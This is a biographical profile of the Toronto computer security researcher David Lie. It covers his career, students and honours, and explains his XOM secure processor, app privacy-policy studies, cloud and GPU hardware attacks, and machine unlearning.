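# David Lie: from secure processors at Stanford to computer security and AI safety at Toronto

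## Education, posts, students and honours

David Lie is a computer security researcher at the University of Toronto, where he is a professor of electrical and computer engineering and, since July 2024, director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society. His doctoral work at Stanford produced XOM, a processor design that protects a program even from the operating system running it. The Vector Institute, in *David Lie*, calls XOM a precursor of the security extensions that Intel and AMD now build into their processors. The Schwartz Reisman Institute, in its own *David Lie*, credits his work with inspiring the technology that secures mobile payments and fingerprint sensors in phones. Lie has a post at both organisations, so neither is a disinterested source, and "precursor" is the safer word. Dates are enough to establish that XOM came first, but a claim of inspiration would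 need some testimony from the engineers who built the later chips.

An operating system divides a machine's processor, memory and storage among all the other programs. To do that, it must be able to interrupt any program at any moment, copy the program's contents out of the processor and restore them later, so on an ordinary machine it can read any data the program holds. An attacker who takes over the operating system can read that data too. In his dissertation, *Architectural Support for Copy and Tamper-Resistant Software*, Lie (2003) gave the example of a bank customer using a trustworthy web browser on a compromised machine. Encryption protects the connection to the bank, but the attacker can take the information he needs from the browser's memory and hijack the session.

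Shared-key encryption uses one secret key to encrypt and decrypt data. It is fast, but the sender and receiver must already have the key. In public-key encryption, the receiver makes a pair of keys and publishes one of them. Anyone can encrypt with the published key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt. This is slower by orders of magnitude, so designers usually encrypt a long message with a random shared key and use the public key to encrypt only that shared key. Neither method protects data while an ordinary program is using it, because the program has to compute on decrypted data. A trusted execution environment, which is a part of the processor, addresses this problem by isolating a program's code and data from the rest of the machine. This often includes the operating system, which can still start and stop the program but cannot read its code or data.

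### Toronto, Stanford, Toronto

Lie earned a bachelor's degree in engineering science at Toronto in 1998 and a master's at Stanford in 2001. The University of Toronto's *Lie, David* dates his doctorate to 2004, while the dissertation's title page is dated December 2003, probably because of the usual delay between finishing a thesis and receiving the degree. His adviser was Mark Horowitz, and the cryptographer Dan Boneh and Chandramohan Thekkath of Microsoft Research also signed the thesis. In the acknowledgements, Lie credited Boneh with sparking his interest in computer security, so he seems not to have gone to Stanford to study it. He also credited two other Stanford professors, Dawson Engler and David Dill, with introducing him to formal methods for checking whether a design is correct.

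Lie became an assistant professor at the University of Toronto before he had his doctorate. His university staff profile, *David Lie*, gives the start date as 1 June 2003. Nearly every entry in the profile begins on 1 June, which looks like a form's default, so the year is probably more reliable than the day. *Implementing an Untrusted Operating System on Trusted Hardware* (Lie, Thekkath and Horowitz, 2003), a conference paper presented that October, supports the year by listing Toronto as Lie's address. He became an associate professor in 2009 and a full professor in 2016.

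Each of those promotions coincided with a period in industry. By his own account, Lie was chief security architect of Enomaly, a Toronto-area startup that Virtustream later bought, in 2009–10, and a visiting research scientist at Google in 2016–17. A paper on one of the projects he worked on there appeared at a leading operating systems conference in 2017. Between those two jobs, he ran graduate studies in his department (2012–15) and was an associate editor of a cloud computing journal.

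Lie's later appointments were outside engineering. He announced his professorship in the Faculty of Law between May 2019 and March 2020, judging by its place in his list of news, and explained that his research had been turning towards privacy, technology and policy. The law faculty calls the post a "non-budgetary" cross-appointment, so his main post remains in engineering. The University of Toronto (2024) mentioned a second cross-appointment, in computer science, when it named him director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute. He had been on the institute's research leadership team since March 2020. In *David Lie appointed to the Schwartz Reisman Research Leadership Team*, Lie (2020) argued that computer security had grown beyond protecting databases, since breaches now cause large financial losses and foreign governments may be behind some attacks.

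### Two research chairs and other honours

A Canada Research Chair is a professorship that the federal government pays for. Each university's allotment of chairs depends on how much federal research money its staff bring in. The university nominates a researcher, and outside experts review the nomination. Individuals cannot apply for themselves, as the Canada Research Chairs Program explains in *Nominate a Chair*. There are two grades. A Tier 2 chair is for an emerging researcher and brings the university $100,000 a year for five years. A Tier 1 chair is for a researcher whose peers regard them as a world leader in the field, and it brings $200,000 a year for seven years.

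Lie has held a Canada Research Chair at each tier. The first was a Tier 2 chair in Secure and Reliable Computer Systems, which the University of Toronto announced in March 2013 in *Professors Khisti, Lie named Canada Research Chairs* and which ran until 2018. He was fairly senior for it, having started his first independent academic post in 2003. Under the program's present rules, a Tier 2 nominee should normally be no more than ten years past that point.

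Lie's second chair, in Secure and Reliable Systems, dates from December 2020. Do (2020), in *Five U of T Engineering researchers awarded Canada Research Chairs*, listed it as a new chair rather than a renewal, and Lie (2020), in *David granted Tier 1 Canada Research Chair in Secure and Reliable Systems*, confirmed that it was Tier 1 and the earlier one Tier 2. About two years separated the two chairs, and the university had to nominate him again for the second.

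Lie's best-known prize came at the very start of his time in Toronto. The October 2003 paper, on how an operating system can manage a machine for programs whose data it cannot read, won an award at the Symposium on Operating Systems Principles (SOSP). Lie and his university call this a best paper award, which is fair, although it was one of several. According to Scott and Peterson (2004), in *Report on SOSP 19*, the committee accepted 22 of 128 submissions and gave awards to five, including Google's paper on its file system.

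In 2008 Lie received an Early Researcher Award, which Ontario's Ministry of Research and Innovation gave to academics near the beginning of their careers. In 2017 he was part of a team that won the Connaught Global Challenge Award, an internal University of Toronto award that funds new collaborations across disciplines on problems of global importance. It provided $250,000 for a laboratory on privacy and transparency that Lie set up with colleagues in law and business.

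In 2023 the engineering faculty gave Lie the Safwat Zaky Research Leader Award, which also recognises leadership of projects with many investigators from several disciplines. Farrell (2023), in *Two ECE faculty members honoured for excellence by U of T Engineering*, mentioned the same laboratory and the Cybersecurity Resilience Institute, a university initiative that Lie headed and that had more than 40 faculty members. Zaky chaired the department when Lie arrived, and Lie (2023) wrote in *David Lie awarded the 2023 Safwat Zaky Research Leader Award!* that the award meant more to him because Zaky had hired him.

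Lie was general chair of the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), one of the main meetings in his field, when it was held in Toronto in October 2018. He also chaired the committee that chose the conference's papers for 2024 and 2025.

### Students and postdoctoral fellows

Lie's research group is the Toronto Systems Security Lab (TOSS). Its roster from about the winter of 2024–25, *TOSS*, lists eight doctoral and six master's students. Lie co-supervised two of the doctoral students with the machine learning researcher Nicolas Papernot. Lie has written that he likes to work out ideas by building prototypes with his students, and most of their theses centre on a working tool for one particular kind of flaw.

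Zhen Huang's doctoral work was on repairing vulnerabilities automatically. His method generates patches from safety properties, which are rules that a correct program never breaks, such as not writing past the end of a block of memory. He presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2019. Michelle Wong studied Android malware. In 2018 she published TIRO, a tool against malicious apps that disguise their code to defeat analysis. In 2022 she presented the last part of her thesis, a method of steering an app's execution so that analysts can see what it does. Beom Heyn Kim finished his doctorate in 2020 and in 2022 published Modulo, a system for finding bugs in distributed software.

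Two more students had completed doctorates by April 2025, when Lie (2025), in *Congratulations to Shawn and John, 2 newly minted PhD students!*, offered belated congratulations. He Shuang had used machine learning to protect people on the web. One of his systems, vWitness, applies computer vision to a user's interactions with a website so that a trusted component can check them. The other, Duumviri, detects trackers, including those mixed with code that a page needs to work. Shengjie Xu worked on memory safety, which means stopping a program from reading or writing memory outside the region it is allowed to use. He designed the processor and compiler together to do this, an approach closer to Lie's work at Stanford than those of the other theses.

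Some master's students stay on for a doctorate. Wenjun Qiu completed her master's in 2020, went on to doctoral work on privacy policies, and held a graduate fellowship at the Schwartz Reisman Institute in 2022–23. Others leave for industry, like Peter Sun, who went to Bloomberg.

Two of Lie's postdoctoral fellows have become professors at other Canadian universities. Mohammad Mannan, who was in the group until 2011, later became an associate professor at Concordia University in Montreal. Lianying Zhao came to Toronto from Concordia and left for a tenure-track assistant professorship at Carleton University. Zhao worked with the master's student Rongzhen Cui on a paper about Emilia, a tool that looks for places where a hostile operating system could mislead a program by returning false answers to its requests. Lie had also addressed hostile operating systems in his dissertation, but he dealt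 with a different kind of attack.

Ivan Pustogarov came from Cornell and developed a way to test Android device drivers, the software that operates a phone's components, without having the phone. Ilya Grishchenko, from the University of California, Santa Barbara, joined around the end of 2024. He co-wrote four of the eight papers from 2025 and 2026 selected on Lie's home page.

### Do phone apps obey their own privacy policies?

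Lie's work with Lisa Austin, a professor in Toronto's Faculty of Law, grew out of his interest in smartphones. He recalled in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI Director David Lie and collaborators awarded $5.6 million for cutting-edge research* that they wanted to know whether apps comply with their own privacy policies.

Half of that question was familiar to security researchers. They can analyse an app's code to find out what data it collects and where it sends them, and Lie already had a tool that helps, PScout, which maps Android's permissions to the functions that require them. Other researchers have downloaded its datasets more than 10,000 times. The other half was interpreting the policy. Suppose a policy allows the company to share information "with partners to improve our services", and the app sends a user's location to an advertiser. Whether that is a breach depends on how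 one reads the policy, and analysing the code can't settle it. Lie said he brought in a lawyer because "we couldn't interpret the privacy policies without legal expertise".

Connaught funding in 2017 established a lab for the partnership, the Information Technology, Transparency and Transformation Lab, or IT3. The third investigator was Avi Goldfarb of the university's business school. The lab aimed to address what the University of Toronto (2017) called a "transparency gap": companies and governments can see more and more of people's lives, while people can see less and less of the technology that makes this possible. The university's accounts differ on who led the project. The law faculty presented the lab as Austin's proposal, with Lie and Goldfarb as co-investigators, whereas the University of Toronto's *U of T interdisciplinary projects receive funding from relaunched Connaught Global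 Challenge* lists Lie as the leader. IT3 later became part of the Schwartz Reisman Institute.

An early product was AppTrans, an analysis of mobile apps' privacy policies that the Canadian broadcaster CBC covered in 2018. Around the same time, Lie and Austin reported on privacy in Android apps for the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, which had funded the study. From then on, the difficulty was the number of policies. A lawyer can read dozens carefully, but an app store has vastly more, so a computer has to do most of the reading. It needs examples labelled by people to learn how, and those were scarce.

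Qiu, Lie and Austin addressed the shortage with Calpric, which they presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2023. Calpric combines crowdsourcing and active learning to get more from a limited labelling budget. Crowdsourcing gives the labelling to many people online instead of a few experts. Active learning uses the model to select which passages they should label next, typically those it classifies with the least confidence, so that they don't spend effort on examples it can already classify. Untrained readers may not label legal prose reliably, however, and their mistakes carry over to any tool that relies on their labels.

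The group also studied the users affected by these policies. For PrivaDroid, which the master's student Weicheng Cao presented at USENIX Security in 2021, it recruited more than 1,700 smartphone users around the world and examined both their attitudes to privacy and how they used their phones. Lie called it the first global study of its kind. Collecting both kinds of evidence from the same people is useful because survey answers about privacy are often a poor guide to behaviour.

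Lie and Austin were still working together in 2025, when they taught a course called Privacy Problems, and in 2026 they published again with Qiu, the lead author Ying Li and four others. *Breaking the Illusion*, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, concerns automated reasoning about violations of the consent rules in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The GDPR requires consent to be freely given, specific and informed, and lets people withdraw it. This standard is stricter than the one Lie and Austin began with, because an app could keep every promise in its privacy policy and still break European law if the user never validly agreed to what the policy describes.

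## The XOM secure processor

XOM was first designed to prevent software piracy. In 2000, software companies had no dependable way to stop customers from copying their programs, because the customers controlled the machines the programs ran on. A customer could read a program's instructions in memory or watch them run in a debugger, then find and remove the ones that checked for a licence.

The usual defence was obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it does the same thing but is hard to follow. Lie doubted this defence in his dissertation, reasoning that if one machine can execute the code, somebody can probably build another that decodes what it does. He and six co-authors wrote in the abstract of the first XOM paper, presented in November 2000, that "no reliable software-only methods are known". IBM sold a hardware alternative, the 4758 card, which had its own processor and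 memory inside a tamper-resistant case, but that processor ran at 100 MHz when the computer's main processor might run at 1 GHz or more. XOM was meant to build the same protection into the main processor.

Lie's six co-authors included his adviser, Mark Horowitz, as well as Dan Boneh and John Mitchell, all of Stanford. The others were Chandramohan Thekkath, then at Compaq's research centre, Patrick Lincoln, then at the research institute SRI International, and Mark Mitchell. By Lie's account, the conference accepted 24 of 114 submissions.

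XOM stands for "execute-only memory", a term that now often has a narrower meaning. Shen, Dharsee and Criswell (2020), in *Fast Execute-Only Memory for Embedded Systems*, use the term for memory on small chips that holds code a program can run but not read, so that attackers can't steal the code or search it for useful fragments. The Stanford design also hides the program's data, and it is meant to protect programs even from a hostile operating system.

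### From the vendor to the chip

Every XOM processor contains a private key that never leaves the chip, and the matching public key is available to anyone. A vendor picks a random key for the program, called the compartment key, and encrypts the program with it once, so every customer can receive the same file. When a customer pays, the vendor encrypts the compartment key with her processor's public key and sends her the result. She can give copies of everything to a friend, but the program won't run on the friend's machine because its processor has a different private key.

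The vendor also has to know that the public key belongs to a real XOM chip. Otherwise the customer could make up a pair of keys, run the program in a simulator and read anything in it. MIT class notes from 2004 on Lie's paper suggest that the chip's manufacturer would have to certify the key.

When the program starts, a special instruction makes the processor decrypt the compartment key and store it in a table on the chip. From then on, the processor decrypts the program's instructions as they arrive from memory. It protects data inside the chip with ownership tags that identify each value's compartment, because encrypting the data for every operation would be far too slow. The tags cover the registers, which hold the values the processor is working on, and the caches, which hold recently used data. If another program or the operating system tries to read a value tagged for a different compartment,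 the processor raises an error.

Main memory is outside the chip, where an attacker can attach a probe to the wires. When data leave the cache for memory, the processor uses the tag to find the right key and encrypts them. To communicate with anything else, a program must use the null compartment, a shared area that the processor does not encrypt and any program can read. Two protected programs can exchange private messages only if they agree on a key and encrypt the messages themselves.

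### Spoofing, splicing and replay

Encryption keeps an attacker from reading memory but not from overwriting it, and a program that runs on altered data may leak its secrets. Lie divided such tampering into three kinds.

In a spoofing attack, the attacker replaces a value with one of their own. Inside the chip, the ownership tag reveals the change because it identifies whoever wrote the new value. In memory, XOM uses a keyed hash, a short check value that the processor computes from the data with a secret key and stores beside the data. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching hash, and the processor halts the program when the check fails.

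In a splicing attack, an attacker copies a genuine encrypted value and its hash from one address to another. A hash of the data alone would still match, so XOM computes the hash from both the address and the data, which makes the copied value fail the check at the new address.

A replay attack puts an old value back at the memory address where it was once correct. Suppose a music player keeps in memory a count of the songs a customer may still play. She saves the encrypted value when the count is ten and restores it after every song, so the count never reaches zero. The restored value and its hash are both genuine, and they are at the right address. In a draft of the 2000 paper, Lie and his co-authors conceded that XOM gave no strong guarantee against this. Changing the key every time the processor wrote a value to memory would work in principle, but the processor would have to keep a key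 for each value it had written.

The dissertation gives a better solution, in which the program hashes a whole region of memory and keeps the hash in a register, where the attacker can't replace it. Updating the hash after any change requires reading the whole region again. A Merkle tree reduces this work by hashing small blocks of data, then groups of those hashes, and so on up to a single root. After a change, the processor recalculates only the hashes on the path from the changed block to the root.

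### How the operating system pauses a program it cannot read

Under XOM the operating system still has to interrupt programs and resume them later, but it can't read their registers. Instead it has the processor encrypt each register and add a hash, and it can then store the result anywhere. To resume the program, it returns the encrypted values to the processor, which checks each hash and restores the value to its original register with the original tag.

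The processor encrypts registers with a separate register key and generates a new key each time it interrupts the program. Registers saved at one interruption are therefore useless after the next, which makes a register a safe place for the hash of a memory region.

Lie and colleagues found that the scheme in the 2000 paper was incomplete when they tried to run a real operating system on it. The operating system couldn't identify which compartment a register belonged to, so it couldn't specify where the processor should return the value. They added an instruction that reveals a register's compartment tag but not its contents. Another problem arose when a program split into two running copies, as Unix programs often do. If the copies shared a register key, interrupting one would make the other's saved registers unreadable, so Lie and colleagues gave each copy its own register key but kept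 the same compartment key for both.

Shared libraries were also a problem, because many programs use the same library code and no single program's key can encrypt it. A protected program has to leave its compartment to call the library, and it can't verify that the library code is unaltered. The 2003 paper recommends building security-sensitive libraries, such as those for cryptography, into the encrypted program.

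### Searching for flaws with a model checker

A model checker is a program that explores every state a simplified model of a system can reach. In *Specifying and Verifying Hardware for Tamper-Resistant Software* (2003), Lie, Mitchell and colleagues used a model checker called Murphi to compare two versions of XOM. The idealized version had only registers and memory, and no attacker. The other had caches, tags, keys and a hostile operating system that could interrupt the program at any point and run its own instructions in any order. Murphi ran the program's actions on both versions at once. If a register that the program could read ever held different values in the two versions, the operating system had tampered with it. Murphi also checked that the program's data never acquired the operating system's tag.

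The 2000 design did not specify exactly when to update the hash of a memory region. Updates add a lot of overhead, so the researchers tried two shortcuts and, using Murphi, found a replay attack on each.

The first was to update the hash only when data moved from the cache to memory. Suppose the program writes A, which reaches memory, and then writes B, which is still in the cache. The operating system can order the processor to discard the cached copy. Memory still contains A and the hash still matches it, so the program continues with the old value.

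The second shortcut was to subtract the old value's contribution from the hash and add the new one's, without checking that the old value was correct. Suppose memory contains B and the operating system replaces it with an earlier value, A. If the program then writes A, the processor subtracts A's contribution and adds it back, so the hash still matches B. The operating system can then restore B, which passes the check even though the program last wrote A.

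The version that survived verifies the old contents and updates the hash at every write to the cache, which can require reading the whole region each time. The study also found that one check was unnecessary for security, because a later check of the tag would catch the same error. It also identified what the operating system must do for a protected program to make progress, such as returning any data it moves. XOM can't enforce this, because a hostile operating system can always refuse to run a program.

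The result does not prove that a real chip is secure. The main model had only three registers, three cache locations and three memory locations. Slightly larger models revealed no new errors, which is encouraging, but a real chip has far more states and can contain mistakes that the model leaves out. The researchers also assumed perfect cryptography and excluded attacks that only gather information. For instance, an operating system can record which pages of memory a program uses by forcing an error at each access. In 2003, Lie thought it was unclear how an attacker would exploit such leaks, but they later became a major line of attack on commercial trusted hardware.

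### What the protection cost

Nobody had built a XOM chip, so Lie and colleagues added XOM to a simulated processor and modified IRIX 6.5, a commercial version of Unix, to run on it. They presented the resulting system, XOMOS, in October 2003. It took about 1,900 new lines in the kernel, the core of the operating system. Nearly all of them dealt with saving interrupted programs and handling signals, which the operating system uses to notify programs of events. Scheduling and the file system did not change, so the researchers expected other operating systems to be just as easy to adapt.

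They first timed the operations they had changed. A null system call, in which a program asks the operating system to do nothing and return, took 11% more processor cycles than on ordinary IRIX. Handling a signal took 27% more, because the system had to save every register in its longer encrypted form.

Complete programs spend little of their time on such operations. The team tested an MP3 player and a benchmark for RSA, a public-key cipher, with five cache sizes and with different amounts of each program inside the compartment. The slowdown was at most 1.0% for the player and 2.0% for RSA. Protecting nearly the whole program slowed it about as little as protecting one small routine, so a programmer would not have to work out which parts were sensitive.

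The slowdown was small because main memory is already slow. In the simulation, a fetch from memory took 150 cycles and decryption added 15. For example, a program that runs 1,000 one-cycle instructions and twice has to fetch from memory because what it needs is not in the cache would take 1,000 + 2 × 150 = 1,300 cycles without XOM. Decrypting at each fetch would raise that to 1,330, or 2.3% more. Programs that use memory more heavily slow down more, and a benchmark designed to do little except read and write memory slowed by 4–5%.

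These figures exclude the part of the protection with the largest performance penalty, which is defending memory against replay. The simulated hardware left that defense to the applications, and the two test programs didn't include it. Citing other researchers' work, Lie and colleagues put the performance penalty of replay protection in hardware at about 25%. They had a preliminary design for connecting such hardware to XOM but had not implemented it. The 2% figure is therefore good evidence that encryption and tagging slow programs only slightly, but it doesn't measure the performance penalty of the full security that the model-checking study examined.

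The simulated processor executed instructions strictly in order, but fast processors rearrange them to avoid waiting, so a real XOM processor might behave differently. At the end of his dissertation, Lie said that the effects of combining XOM with such designs were not well understood, and he listed whether anyone could build a XOM processor as an open question.

### Was XOM a precursor of TrustZone and SGX?

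Lie calls XOM "a precursor to modern day Intel TXT, SGX and ARM Trustzone" in *Hardware/Software Codesign for Security*, on his lab's website. The description fits some of these technologies better than others.

SGX, which Intel introduced in its processors in 2015, is the closest to XOM. It lets a program set aside a protected region called an enclave. *The Road to Trust* (2024) explains that the hardware encrypts the enclave's pages in memory and restores its state after an interruption. Costan and Devadas, in *Intel SGX Explained*, say SGX aims to protect a computation even when all the privileged software on the machine may be malicious. XOM had the same aim. According to *Store-to-Leak Forwarding* (2019), SGX's threat model also allows for hostile hardware outside the processor but excludes side channels, which leak information through observable behaviour such as timing. The XOM study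 used much the same threat model.

SGX and XOM differ in how an outsider comes to trust a program. A XOM vendor encrypts the program for one processor and can hide a signing key in the code, which the program later uses to prove its identity. An SGX processor measures the enclave's code, which need not be secret, as it creates the enclave, and can then prove that measurement to a remote party.

TrustZone is much further from XOM. It divides the processor between a normal world and a secure world. A program in the secure world is protected from the normal operating system but has to trust the secure world's system software, and TrustZone does not by itself encrypt memory. In *ARM Dons Armor*, Halfhill (2003) explained the reasoning behind the new design: operating systems are too large to verify, so it is better to build basic security into the processor and keep the trusted software small.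 Lie began with the same complaint, but XOM programs do not have to trust any operating system, even a small one.

TXT checks the software that takes control of a machine and then relies on that software. TXT grew out of an Intel project called LaGrande. In his dissertation, Lie listed LaGrande among systems then under development and noted that he knew of no documentation for it.

The first XOM paper appeared almost three years before Halfhill's article and about fifteen years before the first processors with SGX. The dissertation credits an earlier design of this kind, Markus Kuhn's 1997 proposal TrustNo1, with both encrypted memory and a way for an untrusted operating system to save a program's encrypted state. Lie claimed that XOM added protection against replay, handled registers individually and allowed two copies of a program to run at once.

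XOM's influence on later designs is harder to establish. When McKeen, Alexandrovich and colleagues at Intel introduced SGX in *Innovative Instructions and Software Model for Isolated Execution*, they wrote of letting applications run "with confidentiality and integrity in the native OS environment". The phrase would describe XOM equally well, but engineers working on the same problem could have arrived at it independently. XOM can fairly be called a precursor of SGX if the word means an earlier design with the same purpose and several of the same mechanisms. Calling it a precursor of TrustZone means little more than that XOM was published first.

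### Protection against the machine's owner

The obvious objection to XOM is that it can take control of a computer away from the person who bought it. In copy protection, the "user is the adversary", according to the MIT class notes. A XOM program can hide its instructions and data from the owner just as well as from a thief. The owner can't use a debugger to find out what the program does with her files, and the vendor decides which processor it runs on. If that processor breaks, she needs either a third party that has kept a copy of the processor's private key or help from every vendor whose software she has bought.

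Lie acknowledged some of this. He wrote that the trusted computing projects of the time had begun as ways to enforce restrictions on digital media, and he saw that vendors could share information and use a processor's public key to track its owner's purchases. He proposed giving the customer a new key for each purchase, signed with a key that many processors share. But if a processor's secrets leaked, the authorities could no longer tell which processor had been compromised.

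The same hardware can also work in the owner's favour. The MIT notes suggest that a shop could use it to keep its website's private key from intruders, and a user of a shared computer could use it to hide login credentials from the administrator. For the bank customer in Lie's dissertation, XOM would stop a compromised operating system from taking her details out of the browser's memory. But XOM did not protect input and output, so the operating system would still control the keyboard and screen and could record her password as she typed it. Lie said only that XOM would be compatible with the secure channels that Microsoft was planning for Palladium, its own trusted computing project.

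## Toronto research on hardware attacks and machine unlearning

Commercial processors now offer much of what XOM was meant to provide, and Lie's group at Toronto has spent several years looking for ways to bypass their protections. A large part of this work concerns side channels, which neither the XOM study nor Intel's threat model for SGX covered.

Programmers who wanted to protect an SGX enclave from side channels therefore had to do it themselves. One way is to have the program time its own work. An attacker who keeps interrupting the program or probing its cache slows it down, so an unexpectedly long delay can indicate an attack. But SGX has no trusted high-resolution clock, so developers used software timers, typically a second thread that only counts. *Aion Attacks* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker can manipulate these timers. If the counting slows down too,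 the program doesn't notice the delay.

Lie wrote in *Congratulations to Wei Huang on his paper on Aion attacks* that these attacks make any defence based on a software timer useless. Defences that don't measure time are unaffected. Huang was the paper's lead author, and it won the best paper award at DIMVA, a conference on malware and software vulnerabilities.

### Encrypted virtual machines

Cloud providers have since moved towards protecting whole virtual machines. A virtual machine behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, and a program called a hypervisor runs many of them on one physical machine. In confidential computing, the hypervisor is untrusted, like the operating system in XOM. It decides where a customer's data go in memory but should not be able to learn what they are.

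AMD's technology for this, SEV-SNP, encrypts memory in blocks of 16 bytes, with a different key for each virtual machine. It also mixes each block's physical address into the encryption, so the same value produces different ciphertext (the encrypted form of the data) at different addresses. At any one address, however, the same value always produces the same ciphertext, and most AMD processors let the hypervisor read it. A hypervisor can therefore tell when a value returns to an address, even if it can't tell what the value is. Researchers had used this leak, called a ciphertext side channel, against cryptographic software by 2021, and AMD acknowledged it in guidance on how programmers could limit it.

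Those earlier attacks had to watch one address over time, because they couldn't compare ciphertexts from different addresses. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way to do so in *Relocate-Vote*. A hypervisor can ask the processor to move a 4,096-byte page of memory (256 blocks), and the processor re-encrypts the page for its new address. If the hypervisor moves many pages through the same location in turn, the processor encrypts all of them with the same key and the same addresses. Memory contains many zeros, so the most common ciphertext at each position almost certainly represents a block of zeros. In the researchers' test, a sample of 4,096 pages, collected in about eight seconds, was enough to learn these ciphertexts. The attacker could then move any page to that location and see which of its blocks contained only zeros.

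The attacker needs control of the hypervisor, which a dishonest cloud provider or an intruder who has taken over the provider's software would have, but another customer would not. The attacker also has to know which application the victim is running and study it in advance. During the attack, the attacker tracks which memory pages the victim uses by making its accesses fail, a leak Lie had noted in 2003. These are heavy requirements, but SEV-SNP is designed to protect customers from a hostile hypervisor.

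According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *University of Toronto team discovers vulnerability at hardware-software boundary in cloud systems*, the student Yuqin Yan did most of the research. Lie led the team with Gururaj Saileshwar, a computer scientist at Toronto.

### What a map of zeros gives away

Yan and colleagues tried the method on three kinds of software. They first tested it against address space layout randomization, a common defence that loads code at unpredictable addresses so that an intruder can't easily find and misuse it. The tables that translate a program's addresses into physical ones are mostly empty, and the positions of the filled entries depend on the random addresses. The team looked for a standard code library in five server programs, each with ten random layouts. On average the attack cut 8,388,608 possible addresses to between 35 and 104, depending on the program,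 and the right address was among those left in 49 of the 50 runs. This alone reveals nothing about the customer's data, and an attacker would still need another flaw to break in.

The experiment on medical images exposed the data themselves. The researchers processed a head scan from a public dataset with OpenVDB, a software library that stores three-dimensional objects as mostly empty grids. While the program was only reading the finished object, the attacker found an average of 4,616 of the grid's 4,626 lowest-level parts. From these the researchers reconstructed the recognisable shape of a head, although they had to fit eight pieces together by hand. The method located the filled points but did not recover the density recorded at each one.

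Their last target was a language model, ReLULlama2-13b, a version of Meta's Llama 2 that uses a function called ReLU. ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so the pattern of zeros depends on the text the model is processing. The researchers gave the model prompts asking for the coordinates of named places, then trained a simple statistical model to guess each place's latitude and longitude from the zeros. On 7,917 new prompts, the statistical model reached an R² of 0.80, where 1 would be perfect prediction. An earlier study by other researchers, with full access to a model's internal states, had reached 0.896.

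This is the least convincing of the three experiments. In the other two, the researchers attacked a running confidential machine, but here they recorded the model's activations directly and blurred them to simulate what an attacker would see. Every prompt also had the same wording, and the original Llama uses a smoother function that rarely produces an exact zero. A cloud provider could not read people's conversations this way, but it might learn something about the topic.

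Letting a hypervisor move encrypted pages is more dangerous than Relocate-Vote alone shows. A group at ETH Zurich reported the same weakness to AMD in the same month. In *Heracles*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2025) placed data they had chosen in the victim's memory and checked whether its ciphertext matched that of the secret data. They recovered passwords, cryptographic keys and the cookies that keep a user logged in to a website.

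### AMD's response

Yan and colleagues reported the flaw to AMD on 22 January 2025. AMD confirmed it, and the researchers withheld their code until 12 August. AMD also added an option that lets the owner of a virtual machine prevent the hypervisor from moving its pages. AMD told the Zurich group that this was a feature update, not a mitigation prompted by their report. The option blocks the step that both attacks depend on, but the older attacks on single addresses still work. With the option on, the hypervisor can no longer defragment memory or move pages to disk when memory runs short.

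A more complete defence stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. AMD offers this on its fifth-generation server processors, but only with suitable memory chips and if the customer's virtual machine requests it. When Yan and colleagues surveyed Amazon, Microsoft and Google for the 2025 paper, none supported it. Schlüter and colleagues could not turn it on even with fifth-generation processors.

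In *Discovering a new vulnerability on confidential computing systems*, Lie (2025) wrote that the flaw affected confidential computing at all the major cloud providers. That is true of their AMD machines, but Intel's equivalent, TDX, always prevents the hypervisor from reading ciphertext. The researchers knew of no way to move pages like this on Arm's design. But all three companies' designs mix addresses into the encryption in a similar way, so someone who could tap the wires between processor and memory might still exploit the pattern.

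AMD considers many attacks of this type to be outside what SEV-SNP is meant to protect against. In its notice on *SNPeek*, a toolkit from other researchers, AMD described the techniques as already known, documented and out of scope. That is a reasonable way to define a product, but customers who rent "confidential" machines probably haven't read the threat model.

### Memory errors in graphics processors

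Many AI models run on graphics processors (GPUs), whose memory can be vulnerable to an attack called Rowhammer. In this attack, a program accesses some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. Attackers could use Rowhammer to take over a machine on ordinary processors, but on GPUs researchers had only managed to damage data, for instance to make a machine learning model less accurate.

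Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) showed in *GPUBreach* that the danger is just as great on GPUs. They flipped bits in the tables that control which parts of GPU memory a program may use. As BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* explains, an ordinary program could then read and change any data on the GPU and, by exploiting bugs in NVIDIA's driver, take control of the whole computer. The attacker only needs to run a program on the GPU, not control the hypervisor, so other customers on a shared machine are a threat, unlike in Relocate-Vote.

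The team demonstrated the attack on one workstation card, the RTX A6000. Error-correcting memory can repair some flipped bits, but consumer cards without it have no protection, according to daily.dev's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer*. The researchers reported the attack to NVIDIA in November 2025 and later to the big cloud companies. CyberInsider's *New GPUBreach attack achieves root access via memory corruption* reported that Google paid the researchers a bug bounty and that NVIDIA said it might update its existing advice on Rowhammer.

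GPUBreach won a distinguished paper award at the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Nicolas Papernot, a Toronto professor who studies the security and privacy of machine learning, was one of the two program chairs that year. He has worked with Lie since about 2019.

### Deleting one record from a trained model

Lie and Papernot's best-known joint work is on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. European law gives people a right, with exceptions, to have their personal data erased. A company can easily delete a record from a database, but a model trained on the record may have memorised it, and nobody can identify the numbers inside the model that hold it. The sure way to remove it is to retrain the model without the record, which is slow.

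*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) reduced the computation needed for retraining by limiting how far each record's influence can spread. Lie and Papernot were the senior authors. The six student authors, Lucas Bourtoule, Varun Chandrasekaran, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Hengrui Jia, Adelin Travers and Baiwu Zhang, contributed equally.

Their method, SISA, divides the training data into separate parts called shards and trains one model on each. It classifies a new input by taking the most common prediction among the models. Each record influences only one model, so deleting a record requires retraining only that model. With 100,000 records in 10 equal shards, that means retraining on at most 10,000 records.

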